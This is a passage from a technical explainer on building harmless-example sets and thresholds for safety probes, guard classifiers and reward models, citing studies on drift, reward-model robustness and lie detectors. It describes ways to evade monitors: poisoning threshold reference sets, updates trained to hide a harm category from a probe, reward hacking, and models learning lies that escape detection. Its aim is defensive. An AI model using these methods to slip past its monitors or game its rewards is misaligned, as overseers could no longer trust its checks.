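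For example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts form a bell curve and the threshold is set so that 1% of them exceed it. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update adds 1.3 standard deviations to every score, the old threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking of prompts doesn't change, and neither does the AUROC.

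Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim predicted in advance that the new average and spread would together explain most of the change in the false positive rate. Estimates based on those two values were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer. However, many of those rates had hardly changed, and among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, 77% of the estimates were that close.

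It's less clear how often a typical update would cause trouble. The rate doubled in eight of the first nine cases, most of which replaced a base model with a chat model. It doubled or halved in only three of the other nine, most of which replaced one chat model with another. But the researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so they can't attribute the difference to the kind of update. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

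### Checking and re-setting the threshold

A developer who has kept the harmless prompts used to set the threshold can run them through the updated model and count how many now score above it, without needing new labels. Shire and Kim tested this method on 156 combinations of update and layer, counting a combination as damaged if its false positive rate had at least doubled or halved. The method identified 93.6% of the damaged combinations and correctly cleared 88.6% of the others. A more elaborate check, which estimated the rate from the average and spread of the scores, did about as well, at 91.8% and 89.8%. Checking for a large fall in AUROC, or a low AUROC after the update, identified 1.9% of the damaged combinations.

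If the rate has moved, the developer can repeat the original procedure with the new scores. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 harmless prompts in each of the first nine cases, and the average false positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The ranking argument predicts this result, because the prompts used to set the threshold came from the same datasets as those used to test it. The repair would probably be less exact for users who send other kinds of harmless text. Berlin recommends a similar routine for security classifiers, with a new fit on harmless scores at every release.

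Resetting the threshold controls false alarms but doesn't restore detection. After the largest shift, the probe with its new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update. Harmless prompts also can't reveal an update that lowers only the scores of harmful prompts. Shire and Kim deliberately trained such updates to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of the three categories they tried, detection fell by at least 10 percentage points in three of five attempts, and neither the check on harmless prompts nor the AUROC rule flagged the drop. A small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed the loss, although the researchers designed that check after seeing the attack's results.

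### Why live traffic is a riskier reference

Instead of storing prompts, a developer could use whatever users are currently sending. Live traffic is up to date and costs nothing to collect, but it includes harmful requests. The developer can allow for this by setting the threshold so that the probe flags the same share of traffic before and after the update. In Shire and Kim's tests, this worked about as well as stored prompts when 1% of the traffic was harmful both times.

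Setting the threshold to flag a fixed share of all traffic failed when the share of harmful requests changed. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful, and the probe flags 40% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, or about 1.4% of all traffic. If the harmful share rises to 5%, the same threshold would flag about 3%. To get back to 1.4%, the developer has to raise the threshold until the probe flags, for example, 22% of harmful requests and 0.3% of harmless ones. The method therefore makes the probe less sensitive as attacks become more common. Shire and Kim found an effect of this size. When harmful requests rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, detection on their main dataset fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%, and when they rose to 25%, it fell to 5% or less.

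Attackers can cause such a change on purpose. With 1,000 reference prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold is close to the tenth-highest score. An attacker who gets ten very high-scoring harmful prompts into the set can therefore raise the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. The method that keeps the flagged share constant was somewhat more resistant. It still caught 15% to 49% of harmful prompts when the attacker supplied 1% of the traffic, but it caught less than 2% of them when the attacker supplied 2% of the traffic.

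A stored set is therefore no safer than live traffic if an attacker can add to it. But the developer can control who adds to a stored set, whereas anyone with an account can add to live traffic. Stored prompts do become outdated as users' interests change. After news from the Middle East, for example, Anthropic's nuclear classifier received conversations unlike those in its test. In Shire and Kim's tests, new prompts already labelled harmless restored the false positive rate about as well as stored ones, so a developer can renew the set from recent traffic if someone first checks the prompts and removes the harmful ones.

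## Rejected answers as negative examples for reward models

A reward model has no alarm threshold, because developers use its scores mainly to compare answers to the same prompt. It also learns from comparisons, by minimising the pairwise loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The probability that the preferred answer wins the comparison is σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is its score minus the rejected answer's score. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, this probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

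Suppose the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its accuracy and its length. One step of training then changes the weights in proportion to

[1 − σ(d)] × [features(preferred) − features(rejected)]

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for neural networks, with the gradients of the two scores in place of the features. The first bracket is close to zero for pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence, so training on those pairs changes the model little. Anything the two answers share cancels out in the second bracket.

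Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, give an example from a safety dataset. A user asks how to launch a cyberattack on a financial institution, and both the preferred and the rejected answer describe ways to do it. This pair can't teach a reward model that refusing is better. The researchers' model gave the two answers scores of 3.3 and 2.1, and gave −1.2 to a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals. (They found that refusal by searching for good answers with low scores, so it isn't typical.)

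The log-ratio formula for probes has a counterpart here. Suppose a developer draws the preferred answers to a prompt from one distribution, p₊, and independently draws the rejected ones from another, p₋. If answers a and b form a pair, the odds that a is the preferred one are p₊(a)p₋(b) to p₊(b)p₋(a). The loss is smallest when the difference between the scores equals the log of those odds, so

r(y) = log p₊(y) − log p₋(y) + c

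where c can be any number and can differ from prompt to prompt. An answer's score therefore depends on how rare such answers are among the rejected ones. If the rejected answers come from a weak model that makes both factual and grammatical mistakes, the score rewards good grammar as well as accuracy. If they come from a strong model that gets only the facts wrong, grammar cancels out.

### When better answers are also longer

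Suppose every preferred answer is 1 unit better and 1 unit longer than the rejected answer paired with it, and nothing else differs. Each training step then raises the reward model's weights on quality and length by the same amount, so they stay equal if they start at zero. The loss would keep falling as the weights grew, so assume a small penalty on large weights stops both at 1.

The model compares a good short answer (quality 1, length 0) with a poor long one (quality 0, length 2). The good answer scores 1 and the poor one scores 2, so the good answer has only a 27% chance of being preferred. A weight of 2 on quality and 0 on length would predict the training labels equally well, so the training pairs can't show that length is irrelevant.

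The developer can add pairs that differ only in length and label them as ties. The loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

which is smallest when both answers get the same score. The table shows the weights that minimise the total loss. The penalty is the same in every row, about 0.06 times the sum of the squared weights for each preference pair.

| Ties per preference pair | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Chance that the good short answer wins |
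|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 27% |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.42 | 61% |
| 4 | 1.43 | 0.15 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.07 | 79% |

The ties push the length weight towards zero, and the quality weight grows to explain the preferences that length used to explain. As with confounders in probe training, this works only for a property that the developer has thought to vary.

### The odd one out

In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) built a task in which all the rejected answers share an accidental property. The prompt lists five foods, four from one category and one from another, and asks which doesn't fit. If the list has four fruits and a cake, "cake" is the preferred answer and each fruit is a rejected one. They trained reward models based on Gemma 2B on 1,000 lists from one category, then tested them on lists from the other four.

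On fruit lists, a model can always answer correctly by picking the item that isn't a fruit. On lists from new categories, accuracy averaged 31.8% over the 20 combinations of training and test category, compared with 20% for guessing. Wu and Choudhury suggest that the models had learned "not the source category". They inferred this from the low accuracy and didn't test it directly.

That rule alone would be right about 15% of the time, even less often than the models were. In a list of four vegetables and one other food, the other food is a fruit about a quarter of the time, and the rule then ranks it last. The rest of the time the list has no fruit, so the choice is random and has a 20% chance of being right, which gives an overall accuracy of about ¾ × 20%.

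The results better fit a softer rule of preferring whichever item least resembles a fruit. The fruit-trained model was right on 64.9% of vegetable lists, where the odd item is often the least fruit-like because vegetables resemble fruit. It was right on only 9.1% of snack lists, where the four wrong answers are probably less fruit-like than the right one.

Wu and Choudhury raised the average to 55.9% without adding any preference labels, by also showing the model unlabelled lists from the new category and training it to represent both categories the same way. A developer with labels for several categories could instead mix them, so that fruit is the preferred answer in some lists and a rejected one in others.

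### Edited answers and tied pairs

Liu and colleagues proposed robust reward model training (RRM), an early general fix, in 2024. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, explain that RRM compares answers to a prompt with random answers to other prompts. A random answer can be as long and polished as a good one, so length and polish become less useful for predicting the label. But a random answer is also off-topic, so it teaches the model little about subtle mistakes. RRM also needs a lot of data. When Pathmanathan and Huang applied it to 42,537 pairs, the training set grew to 340,296.

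Crome, a method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, developed at Google DeepMind, makes more precise changes:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites an answer to make it worse in one of these qualities and, as far as possible, no different otherwise. The original becomes the preferred answer and the rewrite the rejected one. It also improves weaker answers, and then the rewrite is the preferred one.
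3. The researchers place existing pairs of answers, both original and edited, under an unrelated question and label them as ties.
4. They keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The third step produces the ties of the worked example without anyone having to list the irrelevant properties. Neither answer addresses the new question, so differences between them, such as length or formatting, shouldn't affect the score. The ties also help with side effects of the editing. If making an answer less clear also makes it shorter, the model learns about length as well as clarity from that pair, and the tie counteracts what it learned about length.

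Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. They report that Crome beat RRM by up to 5.4 points overall and 13.18 points on safety questions. The table shows their main results for models based on Gemma 2 9B, where the gains are slightly smaller. One version of the reward model compares two answers directly, and the other scores each answer separately, as in the loss above.

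| Training data | Overall, direct comparison | Safety, direct comparison | Overall, separate scores | Safety, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.22% | 77.48% | 79.14% | 69.30% |
| RRM | 82.54% | 74.70% | 83.46% | 73.13% |
| Crome | 87.84% | 87.14% | 85.46% | 84.05% |

The safety gains are large in both versions, but the overall gain over RRM falls from 5.30 points when the model compares answers directly to 2.00 when it scores them separately. With separate scoring, Crome also scored lower than RRM on difficult chat questions, 65.83% compared with 69.15%. The gains don't seem to depend on having a particularly strong model write the edits. When the open model Gemma 3 27B wrote them instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the direct-comparison version still scored 85.15% overall, compared with 82.53% for RRM.

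Much of Crome's advantage on reworded answers seems to come from its higher initial accuracy. On reWordBench, which changes RewardBench examples while preserving their meaning, the direct-comparison version of Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy still fell by 19.78% from its RewardBench level, compared with 21.54% for RRM. The ties also contributed, because every version of Crome with ties was more robust than one with only the edited answers.

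Lu and colleagues keep the same pairs but change the loss, adding a measure of how well a decoder can reconstruct the prompt from each answer. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%. A correct refusal can look off-topic by this measure, so they leave the measure out for pairs where it conflicts strongly with the label.

### Searching for the reward model's own mistakes

Crome's editor has no information about which bad answers a particular reward model scores highly. Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, uses the reward model to find them, and also to find good answers that get low scores. For the good answers, a language model trained to write good answers proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the search picks one that lowers the score while keeping the text fluent. For the bad answers, the researchers train a second language model on reversed preferences and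 search for tokens that raise the score.

They keep a good answer only if it scores below the original rejected one, and a bad answer only if it scores above the original preferred one. These answers form new pairs with the correct labels. They search only from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested these pairs influence the model most. The dataset grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, about a seventh of the size that RRM required.

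The resulting reward models were more robust on average than ordinary or RRM-trained ones when the researchers padded answers or repeated, misspelt or capitalised harmful words, although capitalisation was a partial exception. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each test had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

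REFORM worked only when Pathmanathan and Huang retrained the reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs together. When they trained the existing model further on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.51%, close to chance. Li and Liu's prompt-injection detector likewise gained much less from further training than from retraining.

Bukharin and colleagues train a language model to attack a reward model. The attacker is rewarded for answers that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. Strong disagreement suggests that the answer is unlike the training data and probably bad. The attacks exposed different weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that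 the attack had worked in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Ordinary preference data may contain hardly any rejected answers of this kind, because language models rarely write them. In that case, the training loss has little effect on how the reward model scores them. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data as rejected answers, paired each with an ordinary answer that scored above average, and trained a new reward model. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

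The repair had a much larger effect in training than on a standard benchmark. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.29% to 83.99%, but a language model trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before its answers got worse. Developers often call this decline reward hacking, because the model raises its score without writing better answers. RewardBench probably contains few answers like the attacks, so it couldn't measure most of the improvement.

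Performance peaked at around 1,000 attacks, and the researchers suspect that adding more led to overfitting because the attacks resembled each other. The method also took about three times as much computation as ordinary training, and it can't find bad answers that both reward models score highly.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) added a few hundred obviously broken answers, such as random tokens and truncated text, with a very low reward as a simpler precaution.

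### Answers from the current model or another one

A reward model has to score answers from a language model that changes during training. Developers can collect the reward model's training pairs from that language model, or they can use answers they may already have from a weaker or stronger one.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models trained on pairs of answers from the model under training, Qwen3 8B, with reward models trained on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 chose the preferred answer in each pair and also judged the final models. Training with the reward model built on Qwen's answers gave a win rate of 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for the one built on Gemini's. Combining the data raised the win rate to 30.7% but didn't improve the score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. The researchers suggest that the stronger model's answers taught the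 reward model superficial features that appeal to the judge.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (March 2026) trained reward models on answers from the current model (Qwen3 1.7B), a weaker Llama 3 model, or the stronger Qwen3 8B. Every reward model got better at judging new answers from its own source. But those trained on another model's answers didn't improve results on the final tasks, perhaps because they didn't generalise to the current model's answers.

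Both tests favour answers from the current model, but neither isolates the effect of the rejected ones, because the source of the preferred answers changed too. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (October 2026) comes closer, although it trains a language model directly, without a reward model. The researchers changed only the incorrect solutions to maths problems. Compared with using no incorrect solutions, adding nearly correct ones raised average accuracy by 2.02 points and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts by 3.92 points. Adding clearly invalid ones lowered these measures by 0.52 and 4.03 points.

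Bukharin and colleagues succeeded with gibberish as rejected answers because their reward model gave the gibberish high scores. This made the factor 1 − σ(d) in the update large, so the pairs had a strong effect. For a reward model, a useful rejected answer is one that it currently ranks too high, even if a person would reject it at a glance.

### Lie detectors as labellers

People who compare answers may prefer a convincing lie to an honest answer, which makes the honest answer the negative example. Cundy and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether a lie detector could prevent this. They trained a probe on 5% of DolusChat, their collection of honest and deceptive answers, and used it to help label the rest. In their simulation, cheap labellers preferred lies, while expensive labellers preferred the truth but reviewed only the answers the probe flagged.

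The labelling rule gives an honest answer a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. It then picks the preferred answer at random, where each answer's probability of winning is the sigmoid function σ of its reward minus the other answer's reward. An honest answer therefore wins 88% of the time against a detected lie but only 27% of the time against an undetected one.

With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of honest answers, the probe caught about 68% of lies. With one that flagged 1%, it caught about 91%. Even at 68%, the honest answer wins in most pairs:

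0.68 × 88% + 0.32 × 27% ≈ 68%

When Cundy and Gleave trained language models by reinforcement learning, the models lied in more than 85% of their answers once the probe caught fewer than roughly 70% to 75% of lies. The reward model can learn from its training pairs which lies escape the probe, as well as an average preference for honesty. Reinforcement learning tries many answers and can find those lies. A strong penalty for departing from the original model kept deception low even at 68% detection. Training directly on the fixed pairs kept deception rates under 25% at realistic detection rates.

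A follow-up from FAR.AI, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested larger models. When the detector caught 99% of lies during labelling, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion.

The probe's false positive rate depended heavily on its training data. A post accompanying *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* gives the rates at a threshold that detects 90% of lies. A probe trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest answers from that dataset when it used Llama's activations and 1.9% when it used Qwen's. Probes trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% with Llama and 43% to 67% with Qwen. The false positive rate also rose sharply when the probe was trained on other models' text but applied to the model's own answers. In that setting,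 an 8-billion-parameter model's probe flagged more than half of the honest answers at high detection rates.

In the original method, a false positive only wastes an expensive labeller's time, because the honest answer keeps its reward of 1. A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, has no expensive labeller and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1. If the probe flags an honest answer but misses the lie it is paired with, the lie is labelled as the preferred answer 95% of the time. If the probe flags both, each answer is equally likely to be labelled as preferred.

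SOLiD-Defer led to no more deception than the original method, even in a test where the probe flagged about half of the honest answers. The labelling rule may explain this, because the probe also caught 99% of lies and so almost never flagged only the honest answer. If the probe's errors were independent, about half of the labels were random and the honest answer won 88% of the rest, or about 69% of all comparisons. The false positives weakened the preference for honesty but didn't reverse it. The post still warns that high false positive rates could make SOLiD-Defer worse than the original.

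That risk is probably greater with ordinary preference data. Every pair in these experiments contained one honest answer and one lie, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. When both answers are honest and the probe wrongly flags one, that answer is rejected 88% of the time, however good it is. If the probe flags 14% of honest answers, independently of one another, it flags exactly one answer in about 24% of such pairs (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). If it flags 50%, it flags exactly one in half of them. The reward model would then learn to penalise whatever triggers the probe. Earlier lie detectors were triggered by fiction, unusual code and the word "no".

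## Ways to build a negative set

A developer can generate harmless examples from written rules, sample them from real traffic, search for the ones her current classifier gets wrong, ask experts to write them, or edit harmful examples until they are harmless. These methods fix different errors, so Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Astroware AI have each combined several.

### Written rules for harmless text

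Anthropic trained guard models against chemical weapons mostly on text that a language model wrote from a list of rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call this list a constitution. It describes what the classifier should allow as well as what it should block. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the harmful topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals.
2. List harmless topics too. Anthropic's list has three groups: harmless chemistry (how soap works), harmless topics outside chemistry (a workout plan), and harmful topics outside chemistry (making a fake ID).
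3. Have a language model that was never trained to refuse write requests and answers for every topic. Discard any refusals that appear anyway.
4. Vary the language and style without changing the meaning, by translating the text, paraphrasing it, changing the system prompt, or rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks.
5. Add a fixed set of ordinary harmless queries and train the classifier.

A request for a fake ID is a useful negative example for a classifier meant to detect only chemical weapons. If crime appeared only in the positive examples, the classifier could learn to detect crime in general. The harmless list also includes "purification of natural gas" and developing release systems for a computer program. The harmful rules mention purification and release systems too, so these entries probably keep the classifier from relying on those words.

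A contractor generated the ordinary queries in step 5, according to Anthropic's post about its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The queries did not come from Anthropic's users.

To test how much the harmless rules contribute, Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the examples generated from those rules but kept the fixed set of ordinary queries. The version with the generated examples was over 40% more robust to attacks. Harmless examples can help a classifier catch attacks because the researchers set thresholds to limit false alarms on harmless queries. If those queries get lower scores, the threshold can be lower too, and more attacks exceed it. Leaving out any one of the three groups of harmless topics also made the classifiers worse. This is good evidence that a general pool of harmless queries isn't enough, although it comes from one company and one subject.

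The method fails on topics that nobody thought to list, and on text that is harder than the generated examples. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. Larger classifiers generally had fewer false alarms, so the training data may not be the only cause.

Generated text can also be tidier than real requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a classifier may learn the stylistic patterns of the model that wrote its training data. As a partial remedy, the developers gave the generating model a real prompt to imitate each time, so that both harmful and harmless examples matched the length and tone of real requests.

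### What 0.38% and 0.05% measure

Anthropic has published two figures for how often its classifiers refuse real users, and they measure different things.

Sharma and colleagues sampled 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and compared refusals with and without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic reported in its post that this increase was not statistically significant.

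The 0.38% increase is an average over all conversations, most of which probably have nothing to do with chemistry. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the chat model itself had not refused, about nine times the overall increase. The 0.38% also applies only to the rules on chemical weapons. With the same methods but broader rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%.

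An early prototype with broad rules refused about 44% of traffic. The researchers expanded the harmless rules to reduce refusals, but they also reset the thresholds and added training data, so the improvement can't be credited to the rules alone.

The second figure, 0.05%, comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It is the share of queries that a newer system flagged in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live traffic without acting on the scores. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the result as an 87% drop from the first system. That comparison is rough because the first figure is an increase in refusals, while the second is the share of all queries flagged, including any that really were harmful. The guarded model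 and the rules were also different.

The two systems also differ in architecture. The first used one classifier for prompts and another for responses, and either could block a conversation. In the newer one, a linear probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second stage, where a fine-tuned model scores the prompt and response together. The system combines this score with the probe's, so a false alarm from the probe alone doesn't cause a refusal.

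The architecture probably explains only a small part of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, though. Cunningham and colleagues also trained a new version of the older design, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Another design, with a single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation, refused 0.038%. The thresholds may account for much of the difference, since a developer can get almost any refusal rate by moving them. These production figures don't show how much the harmless training data helped, so the experiment that removed the data is better evidence for the method.

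### Samples of real traffic

A developer can build the negative set from a random sample of real conversations, removing personal details, labeling everything harmless, and using separate parts of the sample for training, setting the threshold and testing. These conversations match actual use better than generated text does, because they include the topics, spelling mistakes and half-finished questions that generated text lacks, in the proportions the classifier will receive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data more representative of production traffic could improve their classifiers.

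To protect privacy, Kramár and colleagues removed personal information from the coding traffic they used to make long prompts. This can leave traces, such as placeholders in place of names. If only the negative examples have placeholders, a classifier can learn that a placeholder means "harmless". A developer should therefore remove personal information from the positive examples in the same way.

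A public collection of real chats may be an adequate substitute for production traffic when setting thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for three of the designs they tested at a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, and those designs refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. These rates were somewhat below the target, but the error is much smaller than the errors caused by setting thresholds on everyday instructions.

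The second obstacle is that some of the traffic assumed to be harmless is harmful. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, using a million unlabelled requests as negatives mislabels about 100 harmful ones.

These hidden positives do little damage in training. Suppose a share ε of the negatives are attacks that look just like the positive examples. For any text x, p(x | negative) is then at least ε × p(x | positive), so

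p(x | positive) / p(x | negative) ≤ 1/ε

With ε = 1/10,000, the ratio can still reach 10,000, which adds log 10,000 (about 9.2) to the score, so an attack can get a very high score.

Attacks mislabeled as harmless matter more when the developer sets the threshold for a very low false positive rate. The classifier from the earlier example catches 90 of 100 attacks at a false positive rate of 0.01%. At that threshold, it flags 100 harmless requests and 90 attacks out of the million. The developer believes that all 190 are harmless, so she raises the threshold until only 100 are flagged. If 60 of those are attacks (an invented split), the classifier now catches 60% of attacks instead of 90%. With a target of 1%, there would be about 10,000 false alarms, so the same 90 attacks would hardly change the threshold.

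Hidden positives also distort tests. At the original threshold, the developer would measure a false positive rate of 0.019%, almost twice the true rate.

To remove attacks from a negative set of a million user requests, a reviewer can check just the few hundred that score highest, because only high-scoring requests affect a strict threshold. But this still requires someone to read users' conversations, which privacy rules may forbid.

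### Mining false alarms

A developer can also let the classifier find its own negative examples. The method goes back at least to Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*. Their program searched photographs for faces by examining one small square at a time. Collecting faces was simple enough, but almost every square of every photograph is a non-face, and nobody could store them all. Sung and Poggio solved this with a loop:

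1. Start with a small set of non-faces, even an incomplete one.
2. Train the classifier.
3. Run it on a series of random images and collect every non-face that it mistakes for a face.
4. Add these mistakes to the non-faces and return to step 2.

They ended up with 4,150 faces and 43,166 non-faces. *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes* used the same loop and started it with 1,000 images of random pixels, which shows how little the first negative set has to contain.

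Sung and Poggio's program compared each square with six typical faces and six typical near misses, which came from an earlier version's mistakes. When they used twelve typical faces and no near misses instead, the share of faces found in 23 difficult images containing 149 faces fell from 79.9% to 69.6%, and false detections rose from 5 to 74. Both versions were trained on non-faces too, so this comparison shows the value of representing near misses, but not the value of the whole loop of collecting mistakes and retraining.

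Later work on images supports mining more directly. *Fine-Grained Hard Negative Mining* (2023) describes a detector for dividing cells in microscope images. Training on 121,738 mined negatives gave better validation results than training on randomly sampled examples. The researchers chose that number by trying different cut-offs. *Sequential Hard Mining* (2025) calls the method standard in this field and extends it to positives that the detector misses.

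Mining is much riskier with text than in face detection. A person can see at a glance that a patch of curtain isn't a face, but a flagged request from real traffic may really be an attack. Mining also raises the proportion of attacks, because it selects the examples that look most like them. In the earlier calculation, 0.01% of the million requests were attacks, but attacks made up 0.9% of the alarms at a 1% false positive rate and 47% at a 0.01% false positive rate.

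Another round of mining becomes more dangerous as the classifier improves. If the developer adds the alarms from the stricter threshold as negatives, nearly half of them will be correct detections that the classifier is then trained to reject.

Such labels also occur in published data. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined the errors of a prompt-injection detector and found that one apparent false alarm was a correct detection. The text was labelled benign, but it asked for software to hijack a vehicle's control system. A developer who automatically mined this dataset for negatives would have trained her classifier to ignore that request.

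The most direct protection is to have people check each alarm before it enters the training data. *Fine-grained Categorization and Dataset Bootstrapping using Deep Metric Learning* (2015) did this for a system that recognises types of flowers. Accuracy improved by 6.9 points, of which 3.5 came from mistakes people had confirmed and 3.4 from new flower images. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) automated the check by accepting an alarm as a negative example only if it didn't overlap much with any face people had marked. This works only if people have marked every face, and real traffic has no such marks.

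Two other approaches avoid the problem by not reusing the flagged text. Li and Liu searched for trigger words, a kind of mining, by testing single tokens, which can't be attacks. Sharma and colleagues looked for categories of harmless request that their classifier refused too often, added them to the rules defining harmless requests and retrained it. In preliminary experiments, this reduced false alarms. Since a language model writes new examples for each added category, neither mislabelled attacks nor users' conversations enter the training data. However, a category that is too broad could still cover some attacks.

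Mining finds mistakes only in the data the developer searches. If that data contains no stories, the classifier may still flag every story after the loop finds no more false alarms.

### Questions written by experts

Experts know which harmless questions in their field sound alarming. A developer gives them the classifier's definition of harm and asks them to write and label requests that colleagues, students or journalists might make. The set is small but hard to classify, and it targets false alarms on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Google DeepMind's experts chose security questions of this kind for its cyber-misuse probes.

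*HaloGuard* uses a format that could make this work more systematic. For each narrow type of harm, its rules list the words the harm shares with legitimate work and the legitimate uses most easily mistaken for it. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation and fire-science education. An expert could fill in such a list in minutes, and a language model could then write the prompts.

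Expert time is expensive, so the sets tend to be too small to measure low false positive rates. Experts may also overlook requests from people outside their profession.

### Minimal edits and crossed designs

A minimal edit changes the label of an example and as little else as possible. The idea is older than guard models. *HaloGuard 1.0* traces it to Kaushik and colleagues, who in 2020 rewrote documents so that the correct label changed but most of the text did not. Classifiers trained on the originals failed on the rewritten versions, and those trained on the rewritten versions failed on the originals.

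*HaloGuard* applies this idea to every type of harm in its rules. In a single step, a language model writes a harmful prompt and a harmless twin with the same topic, vocabulary and style, so that only the intent differs. Harmless prompts close to a harmful topic make up 47.9% of the training data, general harmless prompts 17.2% and harmful prompts 35.0%. On seven benchmarks, the smaller of its two guard models had an average false positive rate of 4.3% and an average false negative rate of 9.5%. These results reflect the whole method, so we can't tell from them how much the twins contributed. Better evidence for editing comes from training chat models, where the 248 matched examples outperformed about 22,000 everyday instructions.

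An edited example can end up with the wrong label. Sharma and colleagues had a language model invent new attacks, along with prompts that were supposed to be harmless. They left all of this data out of their improved classifiers because the "harmless" prompts were too close to the harmful categories and made the labels noisy. Edits can also introduce confounders. Language models tend to write more than asked, according to *HaloGuard 1.0*, so if people wrote the harmful prompts and a model edited them into harmless ones, a classifier could learn to tell the two apart by length.

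A crossed design controls for a confounder across the whole dataset instead of within each pair. The developer lists properties that should not affect the score, such as length, language or role-play, and makes each one equally common in harmful and harmless examples. The questions with forced wrong answers balanced obedience in this way, the FIBS dataset balances several properties at once, and the tied pairs for reward models have a similar purpose.

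Covering every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten yes-or-no properties and a harmful or harmless label, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, and 100 examples of each would require 204,800 texts. A developer can use fewer texts by deciding each property with a coin toss, separately for every example and without regard to its label. Apart from chance differences, each property is then equally common in both classes, so no single property can predict the label. Some combinations will still be rare or missing.

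This works only for properties on the list. It also can't remove a property that is part of the definition of harm, and developers may disagree about which properties those are.

### Holding out one kind of text at a time

None of these methods tells the developer whether her negative set covers enough kinds of text. She can estimate this by pretending not to have one of the kinds she does have:

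1. Sort the harmless examples into kinds, such as facts, stories and code.
2. Remove one kind completely. Train the classifier and set its threshold without it.
3. Measure the false positive rate on the missing kind.
4. Add that kind back, retrain, reset the threshold, and measure again on examples that played no part in training.
5. Repeat with the next kind.

Suppose a developer does this for a lie detector with five kinds of harmless text and 500 test examples of each. She always sets the threshold so that 1% of the harmless text of the included kinds raises an alarm. The numbers in this table are invented.

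| Kind held out | Wrongly flagged when held out | Wrongly flagged once added | Lies caught while it was held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2% | 0.2% | 72% |
| Stories | 38% | 1.0% | 74% |
| Code | 21% | 0.4% | 73% |
| Opinions | 3% | 0.4% | 71% |
| Honest mistakes | 46% | 3.0% | 88% |

With all five kinds included, the detector catches 71% of lies.

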